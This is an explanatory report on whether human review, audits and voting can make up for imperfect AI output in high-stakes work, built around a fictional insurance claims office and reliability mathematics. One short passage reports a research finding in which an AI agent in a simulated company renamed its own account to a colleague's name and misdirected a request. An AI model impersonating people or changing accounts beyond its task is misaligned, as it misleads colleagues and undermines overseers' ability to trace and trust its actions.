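# Can human review and audit make up for imperfect AI output in high-stakes work?

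## The question and the two positions

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft medical notes, legal filings, credit decisions and software, and some of their output is wrong. These errors matter most in high-stakes workflows, where an undetected error can cause serious harm or loss. An organisation that wants to use AI in such a workflow can wait for near-perfect output, with so few errors that people can use it without checking it. Or it can build an error-tolerant process, which is likely to catch, limit or remedy errors before they do harm. The dispute is over whether a good process can substitute for near-perfect output.

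Companies are already making this choice. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported an August 2026 survey of firms that run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Of the respondents, 56% said they let some changes to live software go ahead after automated tests but without human review, or plan to within a year. The July figure was 75%. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect who answered, but both figures are above half.

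### A claims office

A fictional insurance office can illustrate the basic terms. It settles 10,000 claims a month. An AI system reads each file and proposes to pay or refuse the claim, and a human examiner looks at the proposal before the office pays any money.

The AI gets 400 of the 10,000 claims wrong, so its *error rate*, the share of outputs that are wrong before any check, is 4%. An examiner then does a *review*, which is a check on an output before anyone uses it. Examiners spot 300 of the 400 mistakes, so their *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs that a check detects, is 75%. The other 100 are *escaped errors*, which pass every check and lead the office to pay claims it should have refused or refuse claims it should have paid. Examiners also object to 480 of the 9,600 proposals that were right. These *false alarms* harm no customer if they are resolved, but someone has to reopen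 every file that drew an objection, and more than half of those 780 files need no change.

An *audit* usually comes after the fact and covers a sample of outputs or the process that made them. At the end of the month, the office might recheck 500 settled claims chosen at random. If reviewers missed 100 errors among 10,000 claims, the office should expect to find about five of them. Few errors get corrected this way, but managers get an estimate of how many errors reviewers are missing and, over several months, some idea of which kinds of claim those errors occur in.

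The office could also add a senior examiner, who reviews every claim above a certain sum and every claim that a junior colleague has flagged. This is *staged review*, meaning two or more checks in sequence, often with the harder cases going on to a further stage. How much any stage adds depends partly on what the examiner sees first. In an *independent check*, the examiner decides the claim from the file without seeing the AI's answer, and the office then compares the two answers. In a *primed check*, the examiner starts from the AI's answer and considers whether it looks right. The office's ordinary review is a primed check, which saves time because an independent check takes about as long as settling the claim by hand.

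### The case for near-perfect output

Engineers count reliability in "nines", so 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described getting from demonstration to product as a "march of nines". "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said, and a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first. In about 2014, Karpathy took a perfect ride in an early car from Waymo, Google's self-driving venture, and thought the technology was close. By his own loose count, the team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, with more to go.

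Karpathy limits the argument to work where failure has serious consequences. In his view, that excludes many jobs and casual programming by prompt, but includes software that real customers depend on, where one mistake can expose the personal data of millions. The argument is a practitioner's rule of thumb, drawn mostly from one industry, and he offered no measurements for it. Other practitioners have come to much the same view. In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, Gorman (2026) applies it to AI that writes code. He argues that going from 90% to 99% reliability cuts failures tenfold and is as hard as getting to 90% was, and that reaching 99.9% is as hard again.

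Long workflows require each step to be even more reliable. Nikhil Mungel, an engineer, calculated in a guest article for VentureBeat that if each step in a chain of ten succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, the chain succeeds about 90% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 99%. The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that no later step corrects an earlier error, as review is meant to do.

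Some measurements also support the worry that reliability does not automatically improve as models do. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks: GAIA, which poses general research and file-handling problems, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, injected technical faults and asked the models how confident they were. They scored reliability from consistency between runs, robustness to disturbance and the quality of the confidence ratings. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose a good deal, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow base, and they tried only one agent set-up on each.

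In *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), posted on the forum LessWrong, Alyssa Vance estimated how reliable an AI would have to be to match human surgeons and drivers. Vance argued that researchers usually judge a model by its average performance, whereas driving or surgery requires a machine to match people in the worst case. Cosmetic operations on healthy patients kill about one patient in 300,000. If a typical operation gives the surgeon 200 chances to make a fatal mistake, there is one death for every 60 million chances, so an AI surgeon would need to be at least 99.999998% reliable at each of them. The same reasoning gives American drivers one fatal decision in 10 billion, based on one death per 100 million miles and an assumed 100 decisions per mile. For comparison, Vance cited a ceiling of about 99.9% for the best models on a standard test of reading handwritten digits.

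The machine figures in that comparison date from 2022. The human figures are less outdated, though Vance calls all the figures rough estimates. The result also depends on a guess about how many chances for a fatal mistake each operation involves. If there are 20 instead of 200, the surgeon's allowed rate rises to one fatal mistake in 6 million chances.

A larger problem is that the arithmetic starts from deaths, so it measures what the claims office would call escaped errors and is a poor measure of the error rate. It doesn't count a slip that the surgeon corrects a moment later or that a nurse notices. Several readers made similar points under Vance's post. One observed that drivers can correct most bad decisions with another decision. Another pointed out that surgery used to be far deadlier, and that better tools, procedures and training made it safe. A third answered that none of this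 matters if an AI cannot use the same procedures, because people working within them would still be more reliable. That is a fair reply, but it treats reliability as a property of the surgeon and the procedures together. Vance's numbers are a decent guide to how rare the final harm has to be, but they don't show how much of that rarity must come from the surgeon, human or AI.

Some people want near-perfect output for other reasons. *AI demands unprecedented reliability*, another LessWrong post, argues that societies come to depend on useful technologies and suffer badly when one fails, as Ireland did when its potato crop failed, and that they will depend on AI more than on anything before it. In *It's easier to forgive a human than a robot*, the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson suggests a psychological reason. Customers may forgive a person who gets 1% of requests wrong but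 reject a machine until its error rate falls to something like 0.01%. Those numbers are guesses, but if they are even roughly right, part of the demand for near-perfect output is unrelated to how much harm the errors cause, and no amount of review behind the scenes would satisfy it.

### The case for error-tolerant processes

The opposing view starts from the fact that human workers make mistakes too. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a pseudonymous commenter, "potatolicious", who said that production-line operators sometimes make mistakes and that much of a process engineer's job is to design systems that detect those mistakes, limit their effects and make them rarer. According to the commenter, software is unusual among engineering fields because for most of its history programmers could expect a component to behave the same way every time. If so, the insistence on near-perfect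 AI would partly be a programmer's habit, which factory engineers could never adopt because they have always had to allow for human error.

Justworks, a payroll company, applies the argument to office work in *AI Isn't Perfect, and That's OK*. It points out that payroll already involves checks, review steps and reconciliation because the people who run it make mistakes. The company blog post illustrates the view but is not evidence that the checks work.

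Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful version of this argument in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good* (2024). They write that systems that learn from statistics can hardly ever be perfectly accurate, and that the successful ones did not have to be. A weather forecast or a fraud detector is useful if it beats the best existing method, and even in medical diagnosis "we tolerate a lot of error". But they add that people expect a consumer product to behave like ordinary software, so a travel agent program that books the right destination only 90% of the time will fail.

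Both researchers returned to the subject in the 2026 reliability study with Rabanser and colleagues, which ties the amount of error that can be tolerated to the human's role. A person who approves the output before it takes effect is a "reliability backstop", and the researchers say this is why coding assistants are widely used despite being far from perfect. When the output is itself the final action, every error takes effect. An agent that is right 90% of the time may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. The researchers based this recommendation on reasoning and did not measure how many errors human reviewers catch.

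Self-driving offers some support here. Karpathy told Patel that cars with nobody at the wheel still rely on remote centres full of people, so the companies have mostly moved the human out of sight rather than removed them. He added that he did not know the details of Waymo's arrangements.

A process can also limit harm without catching the error. One reader of *AI demands unprecedented reliability* brought up the core catcher, a floor beneath a nuclear reactor shaped to divide molten fuel into portions too small to sustain a chain reaction. Its designers assume that every other defence has already failed. The claims office has simpler equivalents, such as a right of appeal for customers and a way to recover money it should not have paid.

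In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (January 2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders set out a weak point in the process argument. They argue that existing safeguards developed around human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because people get careless when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge and when they are tired, and they will often admit when they are out of their depth. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models scatter their mistakes more evenly across subjects and sound just as sure when they are wrong.

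This would be a handicap for the claims office. An examiner who knows that a new colleague struggles with marine cargo policies can read those files closely and skim the rest. If the AI is as likely to go wrong on a cracked windscreen as on a lost cargo, the examiner can't safely skim any file. Schneier and Sanders conclude that AI needs new safeguards as well as the old ones that still help. They suggest, for example, asking the AI the same question many times in different words and combining the answers, which would try a human worker's patience.

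Schneier and Sanders's essay reports no experiment, and newer models have made it partly out of date. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual rate of success, had improved noticeably. But a reviewer with limited time needs the model to be less confident on the particular cases it gets wrong, which is a slightly different ability. It improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general ones. The errors also showed some pattern, with wrong charges and refunds the most common breach of the rules in customer service. The mismatch that Schneier and Sanders describe probably still exists, but its size seems to depend on the task and the model.

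### What would count as a substitute

In this report, review counts as a substitute for accuracy if the whole process lets through no more harm than near-perfect output would, and if checking doesn't take so much time or money that the AI is no longer worth using.

Suppose the claims office's managers would let an AI settle claims unchecked if it got no more than 10 a month wrong. Suppose also that an examiner needs 30 minutes to settle a claim by hand, that the ordinary primed review takes 12 minutes on average, and that the office now makes 150 uncaught mistakes a month without AI.

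| Arrangement | AI errors before review | Escaped errors | Examiner hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice, no AI | none | 150 | 5,000 |
| AI with primed review | 400 | 100 | 2,000 |
| AI with independent check of every claim | 400 | 10 | more than 5,000 |
| Near-perfect AI, no review | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Primed review saves 3,000 hours but fails on harm, because ten times too many errors escape. To pass, examiners would have to catch 390 of the 400 mistakes, or 97.5%. The independent check catches enough mistakes in this example but saves no time, because the examiners do all the old work and then have to settle the disagreements. A successful substitute would have to let through close to as few errors as the third row, in about as many hours as the second.

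The condition is about harm, which an error count measures only indirectly. A hundred small overpayments may do less harm than ten mistakes that include one refusal to fund urgent surgery. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

Substitution is often confused with the weaker claim that AI plus review does better than people do now. The table supports the weaker claim, since primed review lets through 100 errors where present practice lets through 150, and takes less than half the hours. That may be a good reason to adopt the system, and it is the standard Narayanan and Kapoor apply when they call a system useful once it beats the state of the art. But the weaker claim can be true even when substitution fails by a factor of ten. The gap between the two claims depends on how good present practice is.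 In cosmetic surgery, where there is one death in 300,000 operations, an AI with human review could hardly beat present practice without also coming close to the near-perfect standard. Present practice is much easier to beat in an office that already gets 150 claims a month wrong.

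## Theory: how many errors remain after review

Review can make up for the AI's errors in the claims office only if it leaves no more than about 10 errors per 10,000 claims and takes less time than settling the claims by hand. Meeting both conditions depends partly on how good the AI and the examiners are, but even more on whether the examiners tend to miss the same errors.

### One check and several

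Call the error rate p and the catch rate d. Review misses a share 1 − d of the errors, so the share of all outputs that are still wrong after review is p(1 − d). Suppose the office has moved to a better AI that gets 2% of claims wrong, and its examiners catch 63% of the errors, roughly the rate in experiments where people check other people's work. Of 10,000 claims, the AI gets 200 wrong, and the examiners miss 74 of those.

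Suppose a second examiner also looks at every claim and catches 63% of the remaining errors, so that 27 escape. With k such checks, the escaped-error rate is p(1 − d)ᵏ, which shrinks quickly as k grows. About 10 errors escape three checks, and six checks bring the expected number below one. If this formula held in practice, enough fairly mediocre checkers could match a near-perfect AI.

Even then, three rounds of review on every claim would take longer than doing the work without the AI. A primed review takes 12 minutes in this office, so three take 36, while settling a claim by hand takes 30. Raising the catch rate would be a better use of time than adding rounds, if examiners can be persuaded to check that hard. At a 90% catch rate, only two errors would escape two checks.

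The formula also relies on the doubtful assumption that every check catches the same share of the remaining errors. This would be true only if errors that two examiners had already missed were no harder to spot than ones no one has reviewed yet.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The idea of building a reliable system from unreliable parts goes back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956. He studied how a machine could compute reliably when each of its parts sometimes malfunctions at random. He treated error as "an essential part of the process" rather than as an accident to be eliminated by design.

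His simplest device is a majority vote. Three copies of a machine receive the same input, and the system accepts the answer that at least two of them produce. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. For example, if each copy is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

But the part that counts the votes can also fail, and the result can't be more reliable than that part. The same is true of the claims office. If the clerk who enters approved payments types the wrong sum once in 1,000 claims, the office makes 10 wrong payments in 10,000 however well the examiners work, which is already the most the managers allow.

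Von Neumann also found that repeated voting stops errors from accumulating only if each part fails less than one time in six. Above that rate, the output becomes close to random. Even below that rate, the machine's error rate settles slightly above that of a single part. For example, parts that fail 8% of the time give a machine that is wrong about 10% of the time.

To get below that floor, he stopped relying on any single final part. He sent each signal along a bundle of wires, counted it as a yes if at least 93% of them carried a yes, and added a restoring stage after each operation to correct the wires that differed from the majority. This works if parts fail less than about 1% of the time. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 times as many parts to run eight hours between errors, if each part failed once in 200 operations. Another 25% would make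 the machine 1,600 times more reliable. He considered the method impractical with the technology of the day.

The main criticism of this theory is that real parts don't fail the way it assumes, and von Neumann made the point himself. He called a constant probability of failure "an unrealistic assumption", since a part may fail more often on some inputs than on others. He also warned that without enough randomness in the wiring, errors could persist in a machine instead of cancelling out. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his own findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

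An office can't hire 14,000 examiners, but it can easily run an AI model many times. Whether the extra runs help depends on whether their errors are independent, the assumption that worried von Neumann.

### When checkers miss the same errors

Suppose a fifth of the AI's errors, 40 of the 200, fall in a *shared blind spot*, meaning all the checkers tend to miss them. For example, the AI might misread a new flood exclusion in a way that looks right to everyone in the office. For simplicity, assume that nobody ever catches these 40. To keep the comparison fair, assume one examiner still catches 63% of all 200 errors, which now means 126 of the other 160.

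| Checks on every claim | Escaped errors, independent checks | Escaped errors, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 74 |
| 2 | 27 | 47 |
| 3 | 10 | 42 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 40 |

The first row is the same in both columns, so a manager who knows only how well one round of review works can't tell which column describes the office. By the fourth check nearly every visible error is gone, so further checks remove almost nothing. At least 40 errors remain, four times the managers' limit.

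Reducing the AI's error rate or adding a different kind of check can lower that floor. If the blind spot stays at a fifth of all errors, cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.5% reduces the number that escape from 40 to 10. If the error rate stays at 2% but a different kind of check, such as a program that recalculates each payment from the policy terms, catches 63% of the 40, about 15 remain.

Nuclear engineers face a similar choice. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky explain in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that duplicate systems protect a plant when one breaks, but not against a design fault they all share. Plants therefore commonly run protection systems of different designs side by side, each able to trigger a safe shutdown.

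Checkers can tend to miss the same errors even when every error is detectable. Eckhardt and Lee showed why in a model of separately written programs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains their central idea, that some cases are harder than others for everybody. Suppose an AI makes 200 errors, and examiners miss 10% of the errors in one half and 64% in the other. The average miss rate is still 37%, and no examiner influences another. But after two checks 42 errors escape instead of 27, and after six checks about 7 escape instead of 0.5, nearly all of them from the hard half. The chance that two checkers both miss an error is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across errors. Simply multiplying the average miss rates is exact only if every error is equally hard to spot.

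The classic test of independence, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), used programs instead of examiners. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Engineers had proposed running several such programs side by side and accepting the majority's answer, which amounts to an independent check by software. Every program was right on more than 99% of a million random test cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases, but this happened on 1,255.

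About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, but not that it is useless. They did not blame the written requirements, which they had carefully debugged. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the later theory in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) and found clear evidence that different versions bring some improvement, but no agreement on how much.

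AI makes it easy to produce extra versions of a program, but those versions don't fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting still helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed on 387 cases and a majority vote among three failed on 131. More than two thirds of the possible trios never failed.

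Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit on 224 contest-style programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the average share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain expected under independence. An office that runs one AI five times should therefore expect much less benefit than one that uses five different models, and even with different models, it can't estimate the remaining errors by multiplying the miss rates.

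### Layers of defence

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compared an organisation's defences, such as alarms, staff and procedures, to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

In Reason's picture, as in p(1 − d)ᵏ, each slice stops a share of the errors that reach it. But Reason did not think the holes were randomly placed, and he wrote that mishaps, "far from being random", tend to follow recurrent patterns. Some holes come from active failures, the slips and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the work. Others come from latent conditions, weaknesses that managers and designers build into the system, such as understaffing or unworkable procedures, which can lie dormant for years. If the claims office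 gives everyone too many files, the examiners, senior examiners and auditors will all start skimming at once.

The main criticism of the model is that it is too vague to test. It doesn't define a hole or explain how to work out how often holes coincide, so nobody can use it to calculate the rate at which errors escape review. It is more useful as a reminder to look for common causes. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces how the model developed over about ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall, and presents it as a product of the debates about human error at that time.

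Reason's version of error management aims to make dangerous errors rarer and, because that never fully works, to build systems that can contain the rest. He is therefore not arguing for tolerating sloppy work.

### False alarms

Suppose each examiner also flags 5% of the correct proposals. The examiners then flag 490 of the 9,800 correct proposals and 126 of the 200 wrong ones. Only about one in five of those 616 flags points to a real error.

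The senior examiner who sorts through the flags can make mistakes too. If the examiner upholds one false alarm in 20, the review creates about 25 new errors on top of the 74 that escaped. More rounds of review add more false alarms. If each of six examiners independently flags 5% of the correct claims, about 2,600 correct claims get at least one flag.

The share of flags that are right is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where f is the false-alarm rate. This share falls as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to find but about as many correct claims to flag by mistake. With an AI that gets only 0.2% of claims wrong, about one flag in 40 is right. A senior examiner who keeps finding that flagged claims are correct may well start dismissing flags without checking them properly.

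*The First Positive*, an article on interpreting diagnostic tests, considers a more extreme case, a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false positive, every positive result is correct. If it gives one in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are correct. Missing a tenth of the true cases as well lowers that figure only to 4.5%. When errors are rare, the chance that a checker's flag is correct can depend far more on the false-alarm rate than on the catch rate.

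### Errors over many steps

So far we have treated each claim as a single decision. In work with many steps, small error rates compound, as in Mungel's chain of ten steps. If each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

People's errors compound in the same way. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, puts human accuracy at 95% to 98% for each formula in a spreadsheet. A sheet with 100 separate formulas then has an 87% to 99% chance of containing at least one error. Panko adds that people badly underestimate this chance, and that many guess it is only 15% or 20% when the error rate is 5% per formula.

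Checkpoints change the result. Suppose a 100-step job has a 1% error rate at each step, and a reviewer spots 63% of the faulty stretches of work and sends them back to be redone from the last checkpoint.

| When the reviewer checks | Average number of checks | Average steps worked | Finished jobs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 100 | 63% |
| Once, at the end | 1.7 | 167 | 39% |
| After every 10 steps | 11 | 106 | 32% |
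| After every step | 101 | 101 | 31% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few checkpoints. Checking every ten steps is nearly as good as checking every step, with about a tenth of the checks. These figures somewhat overstate how well infrequent checks work, since they assume that a reviewer is as good at finding a fault in 100 steps as in one. Even with that assumption, no row comes close to near-perfect, because a 63% catch rate isn't high enough for a job this long.

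A much better check at every step can almost completely keep errors from compounding. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a language model to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. It takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers asked for each move separately, sampled several answers and accepted one when it was three votes ahead of any other. They completed the run without errors, using a fairly small model.

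Their formula shows why voting works so well when errors are independent. If each answer is right with probability q and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)ᵏ), where k is the number of votes by which an answer must lead to win. At 99% accuracy and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a million steps, so the full puzzle would be solved about a third of the time. Requiring a lead of four raises the success rate to 99%.

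But the puzzle suits the method unusually well, because every move has a definite right answer and the researchers gave the model the strategy. Few claims decisions are likely to be this clear-cut. The method also depends on the model making different errors on different tries. In two test runs of 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice, but in the full run one move took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers discarded overlong and badly formatted answers, which reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong.

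The 37% figure also assumes that every step carries the same risk. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that this assumption fits AI agents well, with the success rate halving each time a task gets longer by a fixed amount. Ord withdrew this suggestion in 2026 and concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data, on how often agents finish tasks of different lengths, can't establish whether it does. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the risk appear to fall even if it is constant or rising within each task.

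Zhao also cites an analysis of repeated attempts in data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. An agent's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Sending a failed job back to the same agent may therefore help less than the table suggests.

A checkpoint is useful only if the work can go back to it. An office can easily rewrite a draft letter, but it may never recover a payment. If people notice and reverse a share r of the errors that escape review before those errors do harm, the rate of harmful errors is p(1 − d)(1 − r). Reversing half of the 74 escaped errors would leave 37. For wrongful refusals of urgent surgery, r may be close to zero.

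Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents to see how often returning to an earlier point would have helped. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Errors typically entered in the first fifth of the run and became visible much later.

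The researchers also describe an agent in a simulated company. When it needed a colleague's help, it renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to someone else and waited for 81 turns. Wiping the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back.

### What an audit can establish

The monthly audit of 500 claims gives managers only a rough idea of how many errors escape. If 74 escape in every 10,000 claims, the audit should find about four, but finding four is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 200 in 10,000.

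Suppose the auditors find no errors in n random claims. If the true error rate is q, the chance of this is (1 − q)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when q is about 3/n. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 3/n, a result called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons reporting series of more than 30 operations without a death or complication. If the claims office finds no errors in 500 files, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above 0.6%, or 60 errors in 10,000.

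An office must check 3,000 files in a row without finding an error to show that no more than 10 errors escape per 10,000 files. An office that meets this standard can easily fail the test. If five errors escape per 10,000 files, a sample of 3,000 will be free of errors only about 22% of the time.

Stricter standards soon require an impossible amount of testing. Littlewood and colleagues note that rules for aircraft control software are usually taken to allow at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours of flight without a failure to show this, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. The protection software for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, which would take 30,000 tests without a failure to show. Regulators accepted one in 1,000 after a study showed that the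 risk would still be tolerable.

The rule gives an upper limit, which is misleading if treated as a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later decisions can backfire, and recommends using everything known about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several limits makes them even more pessimistic. If 500 files have each passed through ten steps without an error, the limit for the whole process is 0.6%, but calculating a limit for each step and adding them up gives 6%.

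Shared blind spots distort audits in the opposite direction. If auditors catch every error except the 40 in the blind spot, they will estimate that 34 errors in 10,000 remain after review when the true number is 74. Auditing a larger sample would make them more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

Rare but disastrous errors are the hardest to catch by audit. Suppose one of every 10,000 claims involves an error that could kill someone, and there are 10,000 claims a month. A random audit of 500 claims from one month has a 5% chance of including that month's error. After a year of monthly audits, the chance of having found at least one of the roughly 12 errors is only 46%. By the time auditors find one, these errors may already have caused harm.

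The office can improve its chances by choosing which files to audit. If only 200 claims a month involve urgent surgery, auditors could recheck all of them and still have 300 files left for a random sample. But to prevent a death, they would have to recheck the urgent claims before the refusal letters go out, which would make the check a review rather than an audit.

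## Theory: how much checking people will do

The catch rate depends partly on how long examiners choose to look. An examiner who spends 20 minutes on a file will find errors that they would miss in five. The time worth spending on a file depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how hard its errors are to find and how much harm a missed error would do. The time examiners actually spend also depends on what they believe about the AI and what they gain by finding its mistakes.

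### Checking as a search

The standard mathematics of searching dates from the Second World War, when Bernard Koopman worked on it for the US Navy. The work was classified at the time, according to INFORMS, the professional society for operations research.

Suppose an aircraft flies at random over a patch of sea and spots anything within a certain distance of its path. Once it has swept an area equal to that of the patch, it has only a 63% chance of having found a raft there, because it has covered some of the water more than once and some not at all. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives this figure by dividing the flight into n short pieces. If C is the area swept divided by the area of the patch, each piece has a chance C/n of passing over the raft, and the chance that all of them miss is (1 − C/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches e^(−C), so the chance of detection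 is 1 − e^(−C).

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the same law to people who check AI drafts. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/k), where k is the average time it takes to find it. Checkers therefore find 63% of errors in the first k minutes, and 63% of those that remain in each further k minutes.

In the claims office, examiners catch 75% of errors in 12 minutes, which makes k about 8.7 minutes. The managers' standard requires them to catch 97.5%, which would take about 32 minutes per claim, slightly more than the 30 it takes to settle a claim by hand. If this law holds there, the office can't meet its standard just by telling examiners to check more carefully.

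### When checking pays

Suppose an error takes R minutes to repair if the checker finds it and c minutes to deal with later if the checker misses it. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute of later work on average. After V minutes of checking, the chance that a draft still contains an error the checker hasn't found is p·e^(−V/k), where p is the AI's error rate. If there is such an error, the checker has about a 1/k chance of finding it in the next minute, which would save c − R minutes. The checker should therefore stop when p·e^(−V/k) has fallen to k/(c − R).

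The *break-even error rate* is the rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find (k = 5), ten minutes to repair (R = 10) and ten hours to undo if it is missed (c = 600). The break-even rate is k/(c − R) = 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the AI's error rate, p, is lower than that, the best policy is not to check at all. If p is higher, the best checking time is k times the natural logarithm of p divided by the break-even rate.

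| AI error rate | Best checking time (minutes) | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 96% | 85 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 85 |
| 4% | 7.8 | 79% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 85 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0% | 10 |

The last column shows that, surprisingly, a better model doesn't reduce the number of errors that escape as long as the AI is worse than break-even. It only makes the work faster. With a fixed catch rate, halving the AI's errors would halve the number that escape. Here, the checker starts with less suspicion and stops at the same level of remaining risk, so the fall in the catch rate exactly cancels the improvement in the AI. The rule is a special case of one in Koopman's *The Theory of Search* (1957) for dividing a limited search among many places so that the chance of a miss is the same in every place searched.

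In this model, adding one of Karpathy's nines, from 90% to 99% accuracy, saves 2.3 × k minutes of checking per draft. Going from 99% to 99.9% saves the same amount, provided the break-even rate is below 0.1%. Neither step reduces escaped errors. To reduce them without a near-perfect AI, an organisation has to make errors easier to find or repair, or make the checker take their consequences more seriously. Halving k, for instance by linking each figure in a draft to its source, would halve the escaped errors in the example to about 42 in 10,000.

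Higher stakes lower the break-even rate. If a missed error does as much harm as losing 100,000 minutes, the rate is 0.005%, and a sensible checker will keep looking for much longer. The theory therefore predicts that the quality of review depends on the stakes as the checker sees them, not that review of serious matters must be poor.

### Trusting the AI too much

To do this calculation, the checker also has to know how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the checker in Lijo's example estimates the error rate at a tenth of its true value, and the true value is above 8.5%. The checker saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many errors. Once those errors are counted, the loss comes to 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only about seven minutes, so a checker who is unsure of the rate should guess high.

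Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion with a model of workers who divide limited effort among many projects. If the workers judge the AI accurately, a more capable AI improves the joint result. But if they overrate it, a more capable AI makes the joint result worse within some range, because they reduce their own effort too quickly.

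An organisation can correct such beliefs by counting errors. By the rule of three, it needs about 352 drafts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. All 352 must be checked thoroughly, and the result covers only that kind of task. The organisation would presumably have to restart the count for a new version of the AI. For the 0.005% break-even rate, it would need about 60,000 drafts without an error, so in work with very high stakes it may never gather enough evidence to justify stopping the checks.

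### Where the model fails

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that a repaired draft is sound, that checkers never raise false alarms and that they decide in advance how long to look. Relaxing the last assumption changes little. If checkers stop at the first error they find, slightly more drafts go out with an error when the AI is better, 0.84% at an AI error rate of 2% compared with 0.60% at 30%.

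The shape of the search curve matters more. When Lijo tried curves on which the remaining errors become steadily harder or easier to find, the escape rate was no longer constant. Koopman warned against choosing such curves for convenience. In *An Operational Critique of Detection Laws* (1979), he insisted that every numerical assumption about probabilities in the outside world must rest on objective evidence, which Lijo does not have for human checkers.

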